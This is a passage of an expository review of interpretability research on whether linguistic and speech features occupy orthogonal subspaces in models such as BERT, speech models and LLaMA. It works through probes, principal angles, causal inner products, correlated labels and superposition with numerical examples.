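When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained a separate probe for each task, the probes for linguistic and positional tasks used between 19 dimensions (hypernymy depth) and 263 (hypernymy distance). Setting all the other dimensions to zero made practically no difference to the scores. The probes for random trees used the most dimensions, up to 399, presumably because memorising needs capacity.

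They then added the L1 penalty to reduce the number of dimensions the probes used. With the strongest penalty, the probe for dependency depth used a single dimension and still reached a correlation of 0.822, against 0.858 with 137 dimensions. So one number per word, once squared, is enough to put the words of a sentence roughly in order of depth. Dependency distance compressed less well, falling from 0.842 with 189 dimensions to 0.746 with 14. We would expect this from the geometry, because tree distances need a direction for every edge, while depth needs only one quantity per word.

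Limisiewicz and Mareček also dropped half of each probe's dimensions at random. The score for a word's position fell from 0.983 to 0.526, but the score for hypernymy distance fell only from 0.805 to 0.722. They conclude that BERT concentrates position in a few dimensions and spreads hypernymy over many.

These results make it hard to speak of a single syntax subspace. The weakest L1 penalty reduced dependency distance from 189 dimensions to 76 and hypernymy distance from 263 to 92, and lowered each score by only about 0.01. Two subspaces of the reduced sizes would share only about seven dimensions by chance, so finding no overlap would be less surprising than at the original sizes. An overlap count describes a particular pair of trained probes and depends on how strongly training pushed them to use few dimensions.

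### One model, nine languages

In their second study, Limisiewicz and Mareček applied the probe to multilingual BERT, a smaller model with hidden states of 768 numbers. They used English, Spanish, Slovene, Indonesian, Chinese, Finnish, Arabic, French and Basque, with 4,000 sentences from each treebank, and compared three assumptions about what the languages share:

- Nothing. Each language has its own rotation and its own scaling vectors.
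- The scaling vectors. Each language has its own rotation.
- Everything. All languages use one rotation and one set of scaling vectors.

When the languages shared only the scaling vectors, no task's average correlation changed by more than 0.005, and the average for dependency distance stayed at 0.828. When they shared everything, the average fell by 0.015 for dependency distance, 0.016 for dependency depth, 0.030 for hypernymy distance and 0.079 for hypernymy depth.

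The small losses from sharing only the scaling vectors suggest that syntax and hypernymy have much the same shape in all nine languages. Full sharing tests whether they also occupy the same subspace, and the results varied by language. For dependency distance, the loss was zero in English and Finnish, 0.006 in French, 0.027 in Arabic and 0.039 in Chinese. The loss correlated more closely with a language's grammatical distance from English than with the amount of Wikipedia text in that language, a measure of how much of it the model had seen. The largest loss by far was 0.305, for hypernymy depth in Arabic.

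Limisiewicz and Mareček also used the probes as parsers. They trained on eight languages, added between zero and 1,000 annotated sentences from the ninth, and measured the percentage of words that the probe attached to the correct head.

| Language | Loss in dependency distance when everything is shared | No examples: own rotation | No examples: shared rotation | 1,000 examples: own rotation | 1,000 examples: shared rotation |
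| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 0.039 | 34.4 | 52.9 | 60.6 | 57.2 |
| Basque | 0.032 | 39.1 | 58.8 | 66.0 | 63.5 |
| Slovene | 0.006 | 35.4 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 72.4 |
| Finnish | 0.000 | 37.3 | 64.6 | 63.8 | 66.1 |

With no examples, a separate rotation has nothing to learn from, so its low scores say nothing about the model. The informative figure is the one for the shared rotation. A probe that had seen no annotated Slovene attached 70.8% of Slovene words correctly, which it could hardly do unless Slovene syntax lay largely in the same subspace as that of the other languages. With 1,000 examples, a rotation of their own helped Chinese and Basque, made almost no difference to Slovene and did not help Finnish. This is the same order as the losses in correlation, so two fairly different measures agree on which languages share a subspace. (As parsers, the probes are weak. A system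 that fine-tuned the whole model reached 80.1% on Chinese with the same 1,000 examples.)

The separation between syntax and hypernymy appeared again. In layer 7, dependency distance used 142 dimensions and hypernymy distance used 58. They shared none, compared with about 11 expected by chance. The two depth tasks shared one dimension. Because the scaling vectors were the same for every language, the results for the nine languages count as a single confirmation. It also comes from the same researchers, using the same method on a closely related model.

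### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published an orthogonal structural probe of a current language model. Apart from a 2022 study that used the probe to filter gender information, the evidence from this method comes from two versions of BERT. It may not carry over to current models, because BERT processes a whole sentence at once, whereas most current language models process text from left to right. In "Dogs chase cats", such a model computes the hidden state for "dogs" before it reaches the verb, so that state can't reflect the finished tree.

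Researchers still use ordinary structural probes on newer models, as Vigneaux and colleagues did, but these measure only syntax, not its overlap with other features. What the scores mean for behaviour is also uncertain. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 open-weight models and found that how well a probe could extract syntax from a model did not predict how well the model did on targeted tests of English grammar.

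The nearest thing to a joint orthogonal probe is the rotation that Saha and colleagues learned to separate syntax from meaning in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They report that the separation persists through all layers, unlike in BERT. However, their method builds in the separate blocks and works on averages over whole sentences. They also note that paraphrases often share many words, so the "meaning" block may succeed partly by matching vocabulary.

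*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) compared several structures in Llama 3.1 8B, though with a separate probe for each. The probes recover the relations that a short text describes, such as who is whose mother or which object is to the left of which. Across five domains, the subspaces were largely disjoint, except that spatial layouts overlapped clearly with the ordering of variables by size, which makes sense because both involve placing things along a line. The overlap is more informative than the separation because about 32 dimensions were enough for most of each probe's accuracy, and two subspaces that small are nearly orthogonal by chance in a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states.

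Other studies compare features by layer. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that meaning is clearest in the central layers, while syntax stays prominent over a wider range. The broadest of these studies is *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which covers 25 models, from BERT Base to Llama 3.1 8B, and six languages. Its probes predicted a word's lexeme (the "walk" in "walked") and its inflection (the past tense). In English, the linear probes identified lexemes with 0.8 to 1.0 accuracy in the early layers and less accurately in deeper ones. Accuracy on inflection stayed at around 0.9 or higher throughout. The contrast was sharpest in Turkish, where lexeme accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25.

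Selectivity complicates the comparison because it was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for lexemes. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations explain most of the lexeme accuracy in early layers. I'm not sure the control can test that conclusion. A word form nearly always determines its lexeme, just as it determines its random control label, so the real and control tasks are almost the same. Li and Subramani also note that there are far more lexemes than inflections, and that rare words cause many of the errors. The number of lexemes is the same in every layer, so it can't cause the decline in accuracy by itself, but a general loss of readability could lower accuracy more on a harder task.

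The study establishes that the two features are separated by depth, but it does not measure the angle between their subspaces in any layer. In the early layers, where both features are easy to read, the accuracies would look the same whether the subspaces were orthogonal or at 45° to each other.

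## Measuring the angles between subspaces found independently

A researcher can find each feature's subspace separately, with no constraint linking them, and then measure the angles between the subspaces. Unlike a shared rotation, this method can yield any angle. A large angle is hard to interpret, however, because even unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal in spaces with hundreds of dimensions.

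### Principal angles

One angle describes how two lines meet, but larger subspaces need several, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in subspace A and any direction in subspace B. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions orthogonal to those already chosen in each subspace. There are as many principal angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions.

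If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. The entries of Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines of the angles between individual basis vectors. Choosing a different orthonormal basis for either subspace changes the entries but not the singular values.

For example, let A be the plane of the first two axes in four dimensions, and let ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and ½(1, 1, −1, −1) span B. Each basis vector of A meets each basis vector of B at 60°, so

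Q_AᵀQ_B = ½[1 1; 1 1].

The singular values are 1 and 0, so the principal angles are 0° and 90°. The planes share a direction because the two basis vectors of B add up to (1, 1, 0, 0), which lies in A. Their difference, (0, 0, 1, 1), is orthogonal to A. The four pairwise angles are all 60°, so someone who looked only at those would miss both the shared direction and the orthogonal one.

### How orthogonal random subspaces are

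Two random directions in d dimensions have an average |cosine| of about √(2/(πd)). In the 1,024 dimensions of BERT-large, that is 0.025, or an angle of 88.6°. An angle of 88° between two single directions is therefore no evidence that the network separates them.

A random k-dimensional subspace captures k/d of a vector's squared length on average, so the squared cosines of the principal angles between random subspaces of k and m dimensions add up to km/d on average. The same formula gives the expected number of axes that two tasks would share by chance. Dependency and hypernymy distance share no axes, whereas chance would give about 16. This is therefore much stronger evidence of separation than near-orthogonality between two directions.

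The smallest principal angle expected by chance falls as the dimension of the subspaces grows. In 1,024 dimensions, it is about 80° for two random 10-dimensional subspaces and about 54° for two random 100-dimensional ones. An angle of 80° between two single directions, by contrast, would be a sign of overlap.

Noise also pushes measured angles towards 90°. If each estimated direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the true one, and the errors are independent, two estimates of the same feature have a cosine of about 0.25, which puts them about 76° apart. A simple check is to estimate each subspace twice, on separate halves of the data, and measure the angle between the two estimates.

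### Nine tasks during BERT's training

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) used principal angles to track linguistic features during BERT's training. They took checkpoints from five training runs with different random seeds, each lasting two million steps. The public checkpoints started at step 20,000, when performance on many tasks had already levelled off, so the team trained additional early checkpoints. At each of the 290 checkpoints, they fitted a linear probe for each of nine tasks, including part of speech, dependency relations, named entities, topic and sentiment.

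Part of speech and dependency relations had very similar subspaces. Named entities overlapped more with part of speech than with dependency relations, and topic was more distinct. The overlaps were strongest between training steps 10,000 and 100,000 and then weakened. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues interpret this as a phase in which tasks share information before they specialise.

However, the same pattern of overlaps was already present at step 0, before training. Probes for part of speech and coreference scored above 60% even on the random network, probably by memorising words. Two tasks whose labels depend heavily on the word will share directions in any network that represents words, so only the changes after step 0 are evidence about learning.

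The later weakening is also ambiguous. Each probe uses its own weighted mixture of layers, and over the same period the topic probe's weights shifted toward lower layers and the sentiment probe's toward higher ones. The angles could have grown because the probes were using different layers, even if the directions within each layer hadn't moved apart. Measuring the angles one layer at a time would settle this.

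For a single task, subspaces from different seeds were more than 80° apart. Two networks that start from different random weights have no common coordinate system, so this angle doesn't show that each learned a different kind of syntax. When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained on slightly different data from the same starting weights, the angle was only about 60°. The layers where each task was easiest to read also varied little between seeds. I'd treat 80° as a practical chance level for these probes.

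The subspaces kept rotating after accuracy had levelled off. They turned by about 45° between successive checkpoints during the steep learning phase and still by 5° to 20° near the end of training. An angle measured between two features therefore applies only to the checkpoint and network in which it was measured.

### Speakers and speech sounds

Speech models allow a cleaner comparison, because almost any speaker can produce any sound of the language. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) studied networks that learn from unlabelled audio by predicting what comes next. They averaged the hidden states for each of 40 English speakers and for each of 39 phones (individual speech sounds). They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) separately to the speaker averages and the phone averages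 to find the directions along which each set varied most.

In the largest model, with 512 dimensions, they compared each of the top 20 speaker directions with its closest phone direction. The |cosine| averaged 0.13, with a maximum of 0.26. The subspaces are nearly orthogonal, as they say, but a random direction would have a |cosine| of about 0.11 with the closest of 39 others, so the average is close to chance. The maximum is above the roughly 0.15 expected by chance. Part of the overlap seems to involve gender, since two of the main directions in a joint analysis separated male from female voices while also keeping the phones in order.

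An untrained network is a better baseline than random directions. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* that the first two speaker directions aligned very strongly with the first two phone directions in an untrained copy of the same model. Alignment as low as that of random directions is therefore a real change from the untrained network.

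Mohamed and colleagues also argue that a table of cosines treats all directions alike, although overlap matters more in directions along which the averages vary a lot. To compute their alternative, cumulative residual variance, they remove the speaker directions from the phone averages one by one, in order of decreasing speaker variance, and record the fraction of the phone variance left after each removal. The score is the average of these fractions, weighted by each direction's speaker variance, and equals 1 for orthogonal subspaces.

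Suppose the speaker averages have 90% of their variance along axis 1 and 10% along axis 2, and the phone averages vary along a single direction that is at 45° to one of these axes and orthogonal to the other. The principal angle is 45° either way, but the score depends on which axis it is. If the direction is at 45° to axis 1, the first step removes half the phone variance, and the score is 0.5. If it is at 45° to axis 2, nothing is removed until the second step, so the score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

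On this measure, the phone and speaker subspaces were largely orthogonal in all six trained speech models. An untrained version of HuBERT, one of the six, also scored fairly high in its last layers, though below the trained models. Layers with more orthogonal subspaces tended to have more accurate phone probes, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 in the five transformer models. But phone accuracy correlated more strongly with how evenly the phone averages were spread across dimensions, so orthogonality may be a by-product of representing phones well.

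Liu and colleagues also removed the 40 speaker directions from the hidden states and trained new probes. The error in identifying speakers rose from 0.45% to 82.3%, while the error in identifying phones barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.4%. Together, these results show that little of the phone information depended on the directions that identify speakers. The phone result alone would be weak evidence, because removing 40 random directions out of 512 might also have done little harm. Removing directions estimated from 251 other people also raised the speaker error, to 65.5%, so the speaker subspace isn't specific to the voices used to find it.

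### Does independence in the data lead to orthogonality?

Liu and colleagues proposed that the subspaces are orthogonal because a good model of speech should separate speaker from phone, which vary independently in the process that produces speech. If this is right, the subspaces for other independent properties should also be orthogonal, and those for dependent properties should overlap.

Tone languages such as Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai offer a test, because they use a syllable's pitch pattern to distinguish words and some restrict which tones can go with which sounds. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) measured the phone, tone and speaker subspaces in four models, trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. They also calculated how strongly tones and phones depend on each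 other in the test recordings, on a scale where 0 means independence.

| Test language | Start of syllable | Vowel | End of syllable | Orthogonality of tone and phone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandarin | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.002 | Highest |
| Vietnamese | 0.066 | 0.047 | 0.134 | Middle |
| Thai | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.179 | Lowest |

The order matches the hypothesis, but with three languages it would do so by chance one time in six. Gubian and colleagues call the result "far from conclusive".

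The method alone could also produce this order. Suppose a network encodes two yes-or-no features perfectly, along orthogonal directions u and v. In the test data, each feature is present half the time, and the second is present in 80% of the cases that have the first and 20% of the cases that don't. The average state with the first feature minus the average state without it is then u + 0.6v, because the second feature is 60 percentage points more common when the first is present. For the second feature, the difference is 0.6u + v. These two directions are only 28° apart, although u and v are 90° apart.

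Gubian and colleagues found their subspaces from averages of this kind, so dependence between tones and phones in the recordings lowers the measured orthogonality regardless of what the network does. This would also explain why the test language had a larger effect than the training language. A model trained only on English can hardly have learned how Thai combines tones with consonants. Balancing the test data would remove the problem, at least for combinations that occur in the language.

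Tones and speakers fit the hypothesis less well. A tone has to be recognisable whether the speaker's voice is high or low, so the two should be nearly independent. Their subspaces were largely orthogonal, but less so than those of phones and speakers, possibly because tone and speaker both affect pitch and so may reach the network through the same part of the signal.

In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) suggest a different reason for orthogonality. A hidden state in a speech model encodes the neighbouring sounds as well as the current one. If the model used the same direction for voicing (the difference between "b" and "p") in every position, a voiced sound after a voiceless one would give the same sum as a voiceless sound after a voiced one. Using a different direction for each position lets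 the model distinguish the two sequences.

Choi and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average state for voiceless consonants from the average for voiced ones, grouping the states first by the current sound and then by the previous one. They did the same for seven other features and for positions up to two sounds away. Directions for different positions were approximately orthogonal. Within a position, the directions for related features overlapped. Nasality and voicing pointed partly the same way, while high and low vowels pointed in opposite directions.

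Statistical independence can't fully explain this, because neighbouring sounds are not independent. The "s" in "cats" is voiceless like the "t" before it, and the "s" in "dogs" is voiced like the "g". But subspaces in a space of this size are nearly orthogonal by default, so training may not have to push positions apart. The overlap within a position is easier to explain, since nasal consonants are nearly always voiced and no vowel is both high and low.

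### When a few dimensions hold most of the variance

The random baseline assumes that vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, but hidden states often point in very similar directions. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) examined 21 multilingual and English models in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. At the layers where languages shared the most structure, the average cosine between two randomly chosen hidden states was between 0.86 and 0.99. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, two principal components held 98% of the variance at those layers, even though the hidden states had as many as 5,120 dimensions.

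Part of the high cosine comes from an offset that all the states share, and subtracting the mean removes it. The concentration of variance remains. If feature directions vary in the same lopsided way as the hidden states, nearly all of each vector lies in a single plane, and the typical |cosine| between two unrelated features rises from about 0.025 to about 0.6. Unrelated features then appear to overlap heavily. (Angles also depend on the choice of inner product, since stretching one axis changes them without losing any information.)

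Keeping only the directions with the most variance can cause the opposite error. At the layers where two components dominated, a probe trained on those two could not identify which of ten languages a state came from, while a probe trained on the remaining dimensions was right 96% to 99% of the time. A researcher who looked for language only in the top components would have concluded that the network had discarded it.

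PCA on class averages, as in the speech studies, is less prone to this problem because it finds directions along which the classes differ. It can still rank a small difference along a high-variance dimension above a reliable one elsewhere. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting any geometric measure together with the number of components that hold most of the variance and the average cosine between random states. These figures matter when applying results from BERT to newer models, because Qwen3 and SmolLM3, among the newest models in their comparison, have the most concentrated variance.

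*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, which studies syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3, addresses both problems. It represents a sentence's syntax by averaging the model's activations over other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, and its meaning by averaging them over translations into six languages. After clipping extreme values and subtracting the overall mean, it reports a cosine of 0.1 ± 0.1 between the two averages for a sentence.

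This is small, but larger than chance would produce in a model whose hidden states have 7,168 dimensions. Cosines between random directions there would vary by only about 0.01 around zero. A spread of 0.1 matches random vectors in about 100 dimensions, so the variance may still be quite concentrated. Translations also preserve some syntax, which could account for the positive average.

The two subspaces may not be orthogonal even if the cosine for each sentence is low. The study used 96 part-of-speech patterns and about 2,000 sentences, so the syntactic averages span up to 96 dimensions and the semantic averages up to about 2,000. A random subspace of 2,000 dimensions would capture about 28% of any vector's squared length in this model. The principal angles between the two subspaces would be more informative than the cosines.

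The study also removed each average from the hidden states and tested what remained. The syntax score is the accuracy of identifying the part-of-speech pattern, and the meaning score is how often a sentence's paraphrase was among its three closest matches.

| Removed from each sentence | Syntax score | Meaning score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Its semantic average | 0.85 | 0.66 |
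| Its syntactic average | 0.10 | 0.90 |

On these scores, syntax and meaning separate cleanly in both directions. With a second measure, which compares the nearest neighbours of sentences with those of their paraphrases, removing the semantic average hardly affected syntax, but removing the syntactic average made paraphrases noticeably less similar, especially in the central layers. The overlap between the averages is too small to explain this, because at cosines of around 0.1, removing the syntactic average takes away only 1% or 2% of the semantic average's squared length. The study suggests that the syntactic average contains information, such as where the nouns stand relative to the verb, that also contributes to meaning.

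### Inferring orthogonality from accuracy

Some claims of orthogonality rest on probe accuracy rather than a measured angle. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) rewrote prompts in styles that linguists associate with women or with men, for example by adding or removing hedges such as "maybe". They combined both styles with typically male and female sign-off names. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, probes identified the style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%, both performing best at layer 5. The style probe remained about 98% accurate when trained only on prompts with women's names or only on prompts with men's names. They infer from this that style and name gender occupy "largely orthogonal subspaces".

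The accuracies don't support that inference. If the network adds one vector for style and another for the gender of the name, restricting the data to one gender shifts every state by roughly the same amount. A linear probe can correct for the shift with its constant term, so its accuracy would be just as high even if the two vectors were at 45° to each other.

Measuring the angle between the two probes would be an improvement, but it might not be enough here. The experiment had 2,068 prompts for 3,072 dimensions, and the name probe was weak, so its direction is probably noisy. A noisy direction would look nearly orthogonal to the style direction whatever the true angle. Training the name probe separately on each half of the prompts and comparing the two directions would show whether the probe is stable enough for the angle to be informative.

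## What orthogonality can and cannot establish in theory

With unlimited data and no noise, a researcher could measure the angle between two feature directions exactly. The measurement would still establish less than it seems to, because the same arrangement of features can produce different angles depending on the coordinates, the kind of direction and the data.

### Recoding the output layer

To predict the next token, a language model takes the dot product of its final hidden vector h with an output vector u for each token in the vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities. Suppose someone multiplies every hidden vector by an invertible matrix A and every output vector by its inverse transpose, A⁻ᵀ. Each score becomes

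(Ah)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀu) = hᵀu,

so every prediction stays the same. With

A = [1 1; 0 1] and A⁻ᵀ = [1 0; −1 1],

the vectors h = (1, 2) and u = (2, 3) become (3, 2) and (2, 1), and their dot product is 8 both before and after. But the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the space of hidden vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 1), so a right angle turns into 45°. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the training objective depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it can't favour one set of angles over another.

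Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which quantities each type of coordinate change preserves. In this table, the quantities preserved in each row include all those in the rows above it.

| Change of coordinates | What it preserves |
| --- | --- |
| Any invertible map | Rank, and the number of dimensions two subspaces share |
| Rotation with uniform rescaling | Angles, principal angles, leading principal components |
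| Rotation alone | Lengths and distances |

At the output layer, it makes sense to say that two feature subspaces share no direction, but calling them orthogonal requires a reason to prefer one inner product over others.

### The causal inner product

An inner product generalises the dot product to aᵀMb, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The ordinary dot product is the case M = I. Park and colleagues choose M based on what concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. A causal inner product makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

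To estimate the inner product, they assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one separable concept helps little in guessing another. Knowing that the word is French, for example, doesn't help much in guessing its gender. This assumption still leaves one free parameter per dimension, and they have no principle for setting these parameters. They choose the simplest option, M = Cov(u)⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors. Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening the output vectors, so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and then taking the ordinary dot product.

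This choice does survive the recoding. Suppose the output vectors start with covariance I, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal under M. Multiplying by A⁻ᵀ turns these directions into (1, −1) and (0, 1), which are 135° apart under the ordinary dot product. But M becomes [2 1; 1 1], and (1, −1)M(0, 1)ᵀ = 0, so they are still orthogonal under the new M.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, using pairs of words that differ in one concept. Most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. To their surprise, this was also largely true under the ordinary dot product, although the direction for word frequency overlapped with many others. In Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product of the two reflected meaning.

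Their follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), covers concepts that can't vary independently, such as "animal" and "mammal". Making the next word more likely to be an animal should not change the relative chances of a mammal and a bird. They prove that, if the concepts have exact vector representations with this property, the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". For example, the vectors could be (2, 0) for "animal", (2, 1) for "mammal" and (2, −1) for "bird". "Animal" and "mammal" are then only 27° apart, but the step from one to the other, (0, 1), is orthogonal to "animal". Coenen and colleagues also used perpendicular steps to embed a tree so that squared distances match tree distances. For 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma-2B, the step from grandparent to parent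 was close to orthogonal to the step from parent to child, as predicted.

### Would any concepts look orthogonal?

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran the same code on categories that should not have this structure. Words for joy and sadness came out orthogonal rather than opposite. Categories made of about a hundred unrelated objects each also came out orthogonal, and so did the animal categories when random numbers replaced the trained output vectors.

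They explain that if a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all token vectors exactly orthogonal, and any consistent hierarchy over those tokens, however arbitrary, would satisfy the theorem. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions and about 256,000 tokens, so its token vectors can't all be exactly orthogonal, but random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with cosines of only about 0.02.

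The emotion result is the least damaging of the three. In this framework, a word outside a category should project to zero on the category's vector, so "joy" need not point away from "sadness". The other two results are serious because they mean that these right angles are not evidence that the model learned the hierarchy. They don't affect a separate test, in which Park and colleagues fitted each concept's vector on 80% of its words and found that the other 20% projected onto it roughly as predicted. An arbitrary list of words should fail that test. The evidence for linear concept directions is therefore stronger than the evidence that the right angles between them are meaningful.

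Later work is similarly divided. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that 28 contrasts between pairs of languages are largely separable under the causal inner product in three models, but the same objection applies. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives whitening some practical support, since a dictionary learned from unwhitened output vectors had no coherent meaning. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues that the hierarchy is real but does not require exactly orthogonal concepts. Word co-occurrence statistics are enough to predict principal components that separate a taxonomy from coarse to fine, and the approximate orthogonality follows from those components.

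### Why ordinary length matters inside the network

Park and colleagues' result applies only to the output layer, and they say that whitening the output vectors does not work for internal layers. Most probing is done on internal layers, where the network's own normalisation steps restrict the choice of coordinates.

RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides each hidden state by the root mean square of its entries, which is proportional to the state's length. Before recoding with A, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1. Afterwards, their lengths are 1 and √2, so normalisation shrinks the second by an extra factor of √2. The next layer's weights are the same for every input, so they can't undo a factor that varies between inputs. A rotation avoids the problem because it preserves all lengths.

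The argument in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) no longer works for arbitrary invertible matrices when the model has normalisation layers, but it still works for orthogonal ones. *ARO* (2026) describes how to rotate together all the matrices that read or write the hidden states without changing the output of an RMSNorm transformer. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), leaving RMSNorm's learned per-dimension weights in place generally permits only reordering dimensions and flipping signs. All these permitted changes preserve angles.

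Ordinary angles between hidden states are therefore not merely a result of the choice of coordinates. The same network does contain exceptions. Attention compares tokens through the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector, and Yao and colleagues show that standard attention allows the same free recoding of these vectors as the output layer does.

The length of a hidden state also matters in practice. Vardhan and Teja (2026) shifted hidden states in the Pythia models by equal distances, changing either their direction or their length. Changing the direction harmed next-token prediction up to 42.9 times more, but changing the length reduced accuracy on subject-verb agreement by 20.4%, compared with 1.6% for changing the direction.

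None of this gives right angles a special role. A later layer can read a hidden state along any direction, so two features at 60° can be as usable as two at 90°.

### Writing and reading directions

A feature has a writing direction, along which the hidden state moves when the feature changes, and a reading direction, whose dot product with the hidden state gives the feature's value. The two directions coincide when all the features are orthogonal, but not in general.

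Suppose a network writes two features with values a and b along unit vectors at 60°:

h = a(1, 0) + b(½, √3/2).

To read a without interference from b, a probe needs a direction orthogonal to the second writing direction. That direction is (1, −1/√3), and its dot product with h is a. The corresponding direction for b is (0, 2/√3). The cosine between the two reading directions is −½, so they are 120° apart.

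The difference matters for interventions. Adding (1, 0) to h raises a by 1 and does not change b. Raising a by 1 along its reading direction instead also lowers b by ½. Park and colleagues state the general rule that, for separable concepts, the direction that changes one concept must be orthogonal to the directions that measure the others. They used the causal inner product, which converts one kind of direction into the other, to turn a measured gender direction into one they could add to hidden vectors. With the prompt "Long live the", this intervention made "queen" replace "king" as the most likely next word. In a set of similar prompts, it did not change the relative probabilities of "king" and "King".

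Writing directions and reading directions are both lists of d numbers, and Yao and colleagues document how often researchers treat them as interchangeable. The recoding with A multiplies writing directions by A and reading directions by A⁻ᵀ, so comparing the two by cosine presupposes an inner product.

With three or more features, a right angle between two reading directions does not guarantee a right angle between the corresponding writing directions. Suppose a network writes three features along (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, 1). The reading directions are then (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The first two reading directions are 90° apart, although the network writes those two features along directions 60° apart.

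The axes of an orthogonal structural probe are directions along which the probe reads a feature, whereas the class averages in the speech studies give the directions along which a network writes one. The absence of overlap between syntax and hypernymy in BERT therefore shows that a probe can read them from orthogonal subspaces, but not how BERT writes them.

### Correlated labels

The earlier example of tones and phones, in which perpendicular features appeared to be 28° apart, is one case of a general formula. If the two features have correlation ρ, the difference of means (the average state with a feature minus the average without it) is u + ρv for the first and ρu + v for the second, where u and v are the perpendicular unit vectors along which the network writes them. The cosine between these estimates is

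2ρ/(1 + ρ²).

At ρ = 0.5, where the two features agree in 75% of cases, the cosine is 0.8 and the angle is 37°. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the angle to 79°.

The error can also hide an overlap. If the features correlate at −0.5 and the network writes them along directions only 37° apart, the same calculation gives a cosine of zero. Interpreting any angle between differences of means therefore requires knowing the correlation between the labels.

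Linear regression fixes this when there is no noise. In the perpendicular case, uᵀh equals the first feature's value exactly, so a regression with no error must recover u. For the same reason, regressing on the second feature recovers v. In effect, regression multiplies the tilted difference of means by the inverse covariance of the hidden states, which removes the tilt.

Noise brings part of the tilt back. If each axis carries as much noise as signal, regression at ρ = 0.5 gives directions 58° apart. The fit is still correct, because the second feature helps predict the first when the evidence for the first is noisy. As the noise grows, the angle approaches the 37° of the difference of means. Accurate probes are therefore less prone to this tilt, but a weak probe can rely heavily on a correlated feature.

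Balancing the data, the remedy in the tone example, also works for regression. Another remedy is to compare paired words. Park and colleagues note that if French text is disproportionately about men, a probe for language can pick up gender, whereas the difference between a French word and its English translation does not. The words in each pair must differ only in the feature of interest, however. Golechha and colleagues observe that "king" and "queen" differ in their first letter and their rank in a pack of cards as well as in gender.

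### More features than dimensions

A 1,024-dimensional space can hold at most 1,024 mutually orthogonal directions, and only eight mutually orthogonal subspaces of 126 dimensions, the size of the one the joint probe used for dependency distance. A language model probably represents far more than 1,024 features. The superposition hypothesis is that it does so by letting their directions overlap slightly.

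*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studied this with small networks that compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When many features were active at once, a network with two dimensions represented the two most important features along orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser (each active less often), the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, and the features' directions formed regular shapes.

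Five feature directions in two dimensions can form a pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. When only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A threshold slightly above 0.31 selects only the correct feature. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, the dot product is only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is inactive. The same threshold then selects only feature 2 and misses both active features. Superposition therefore works only if such combinations are rare.

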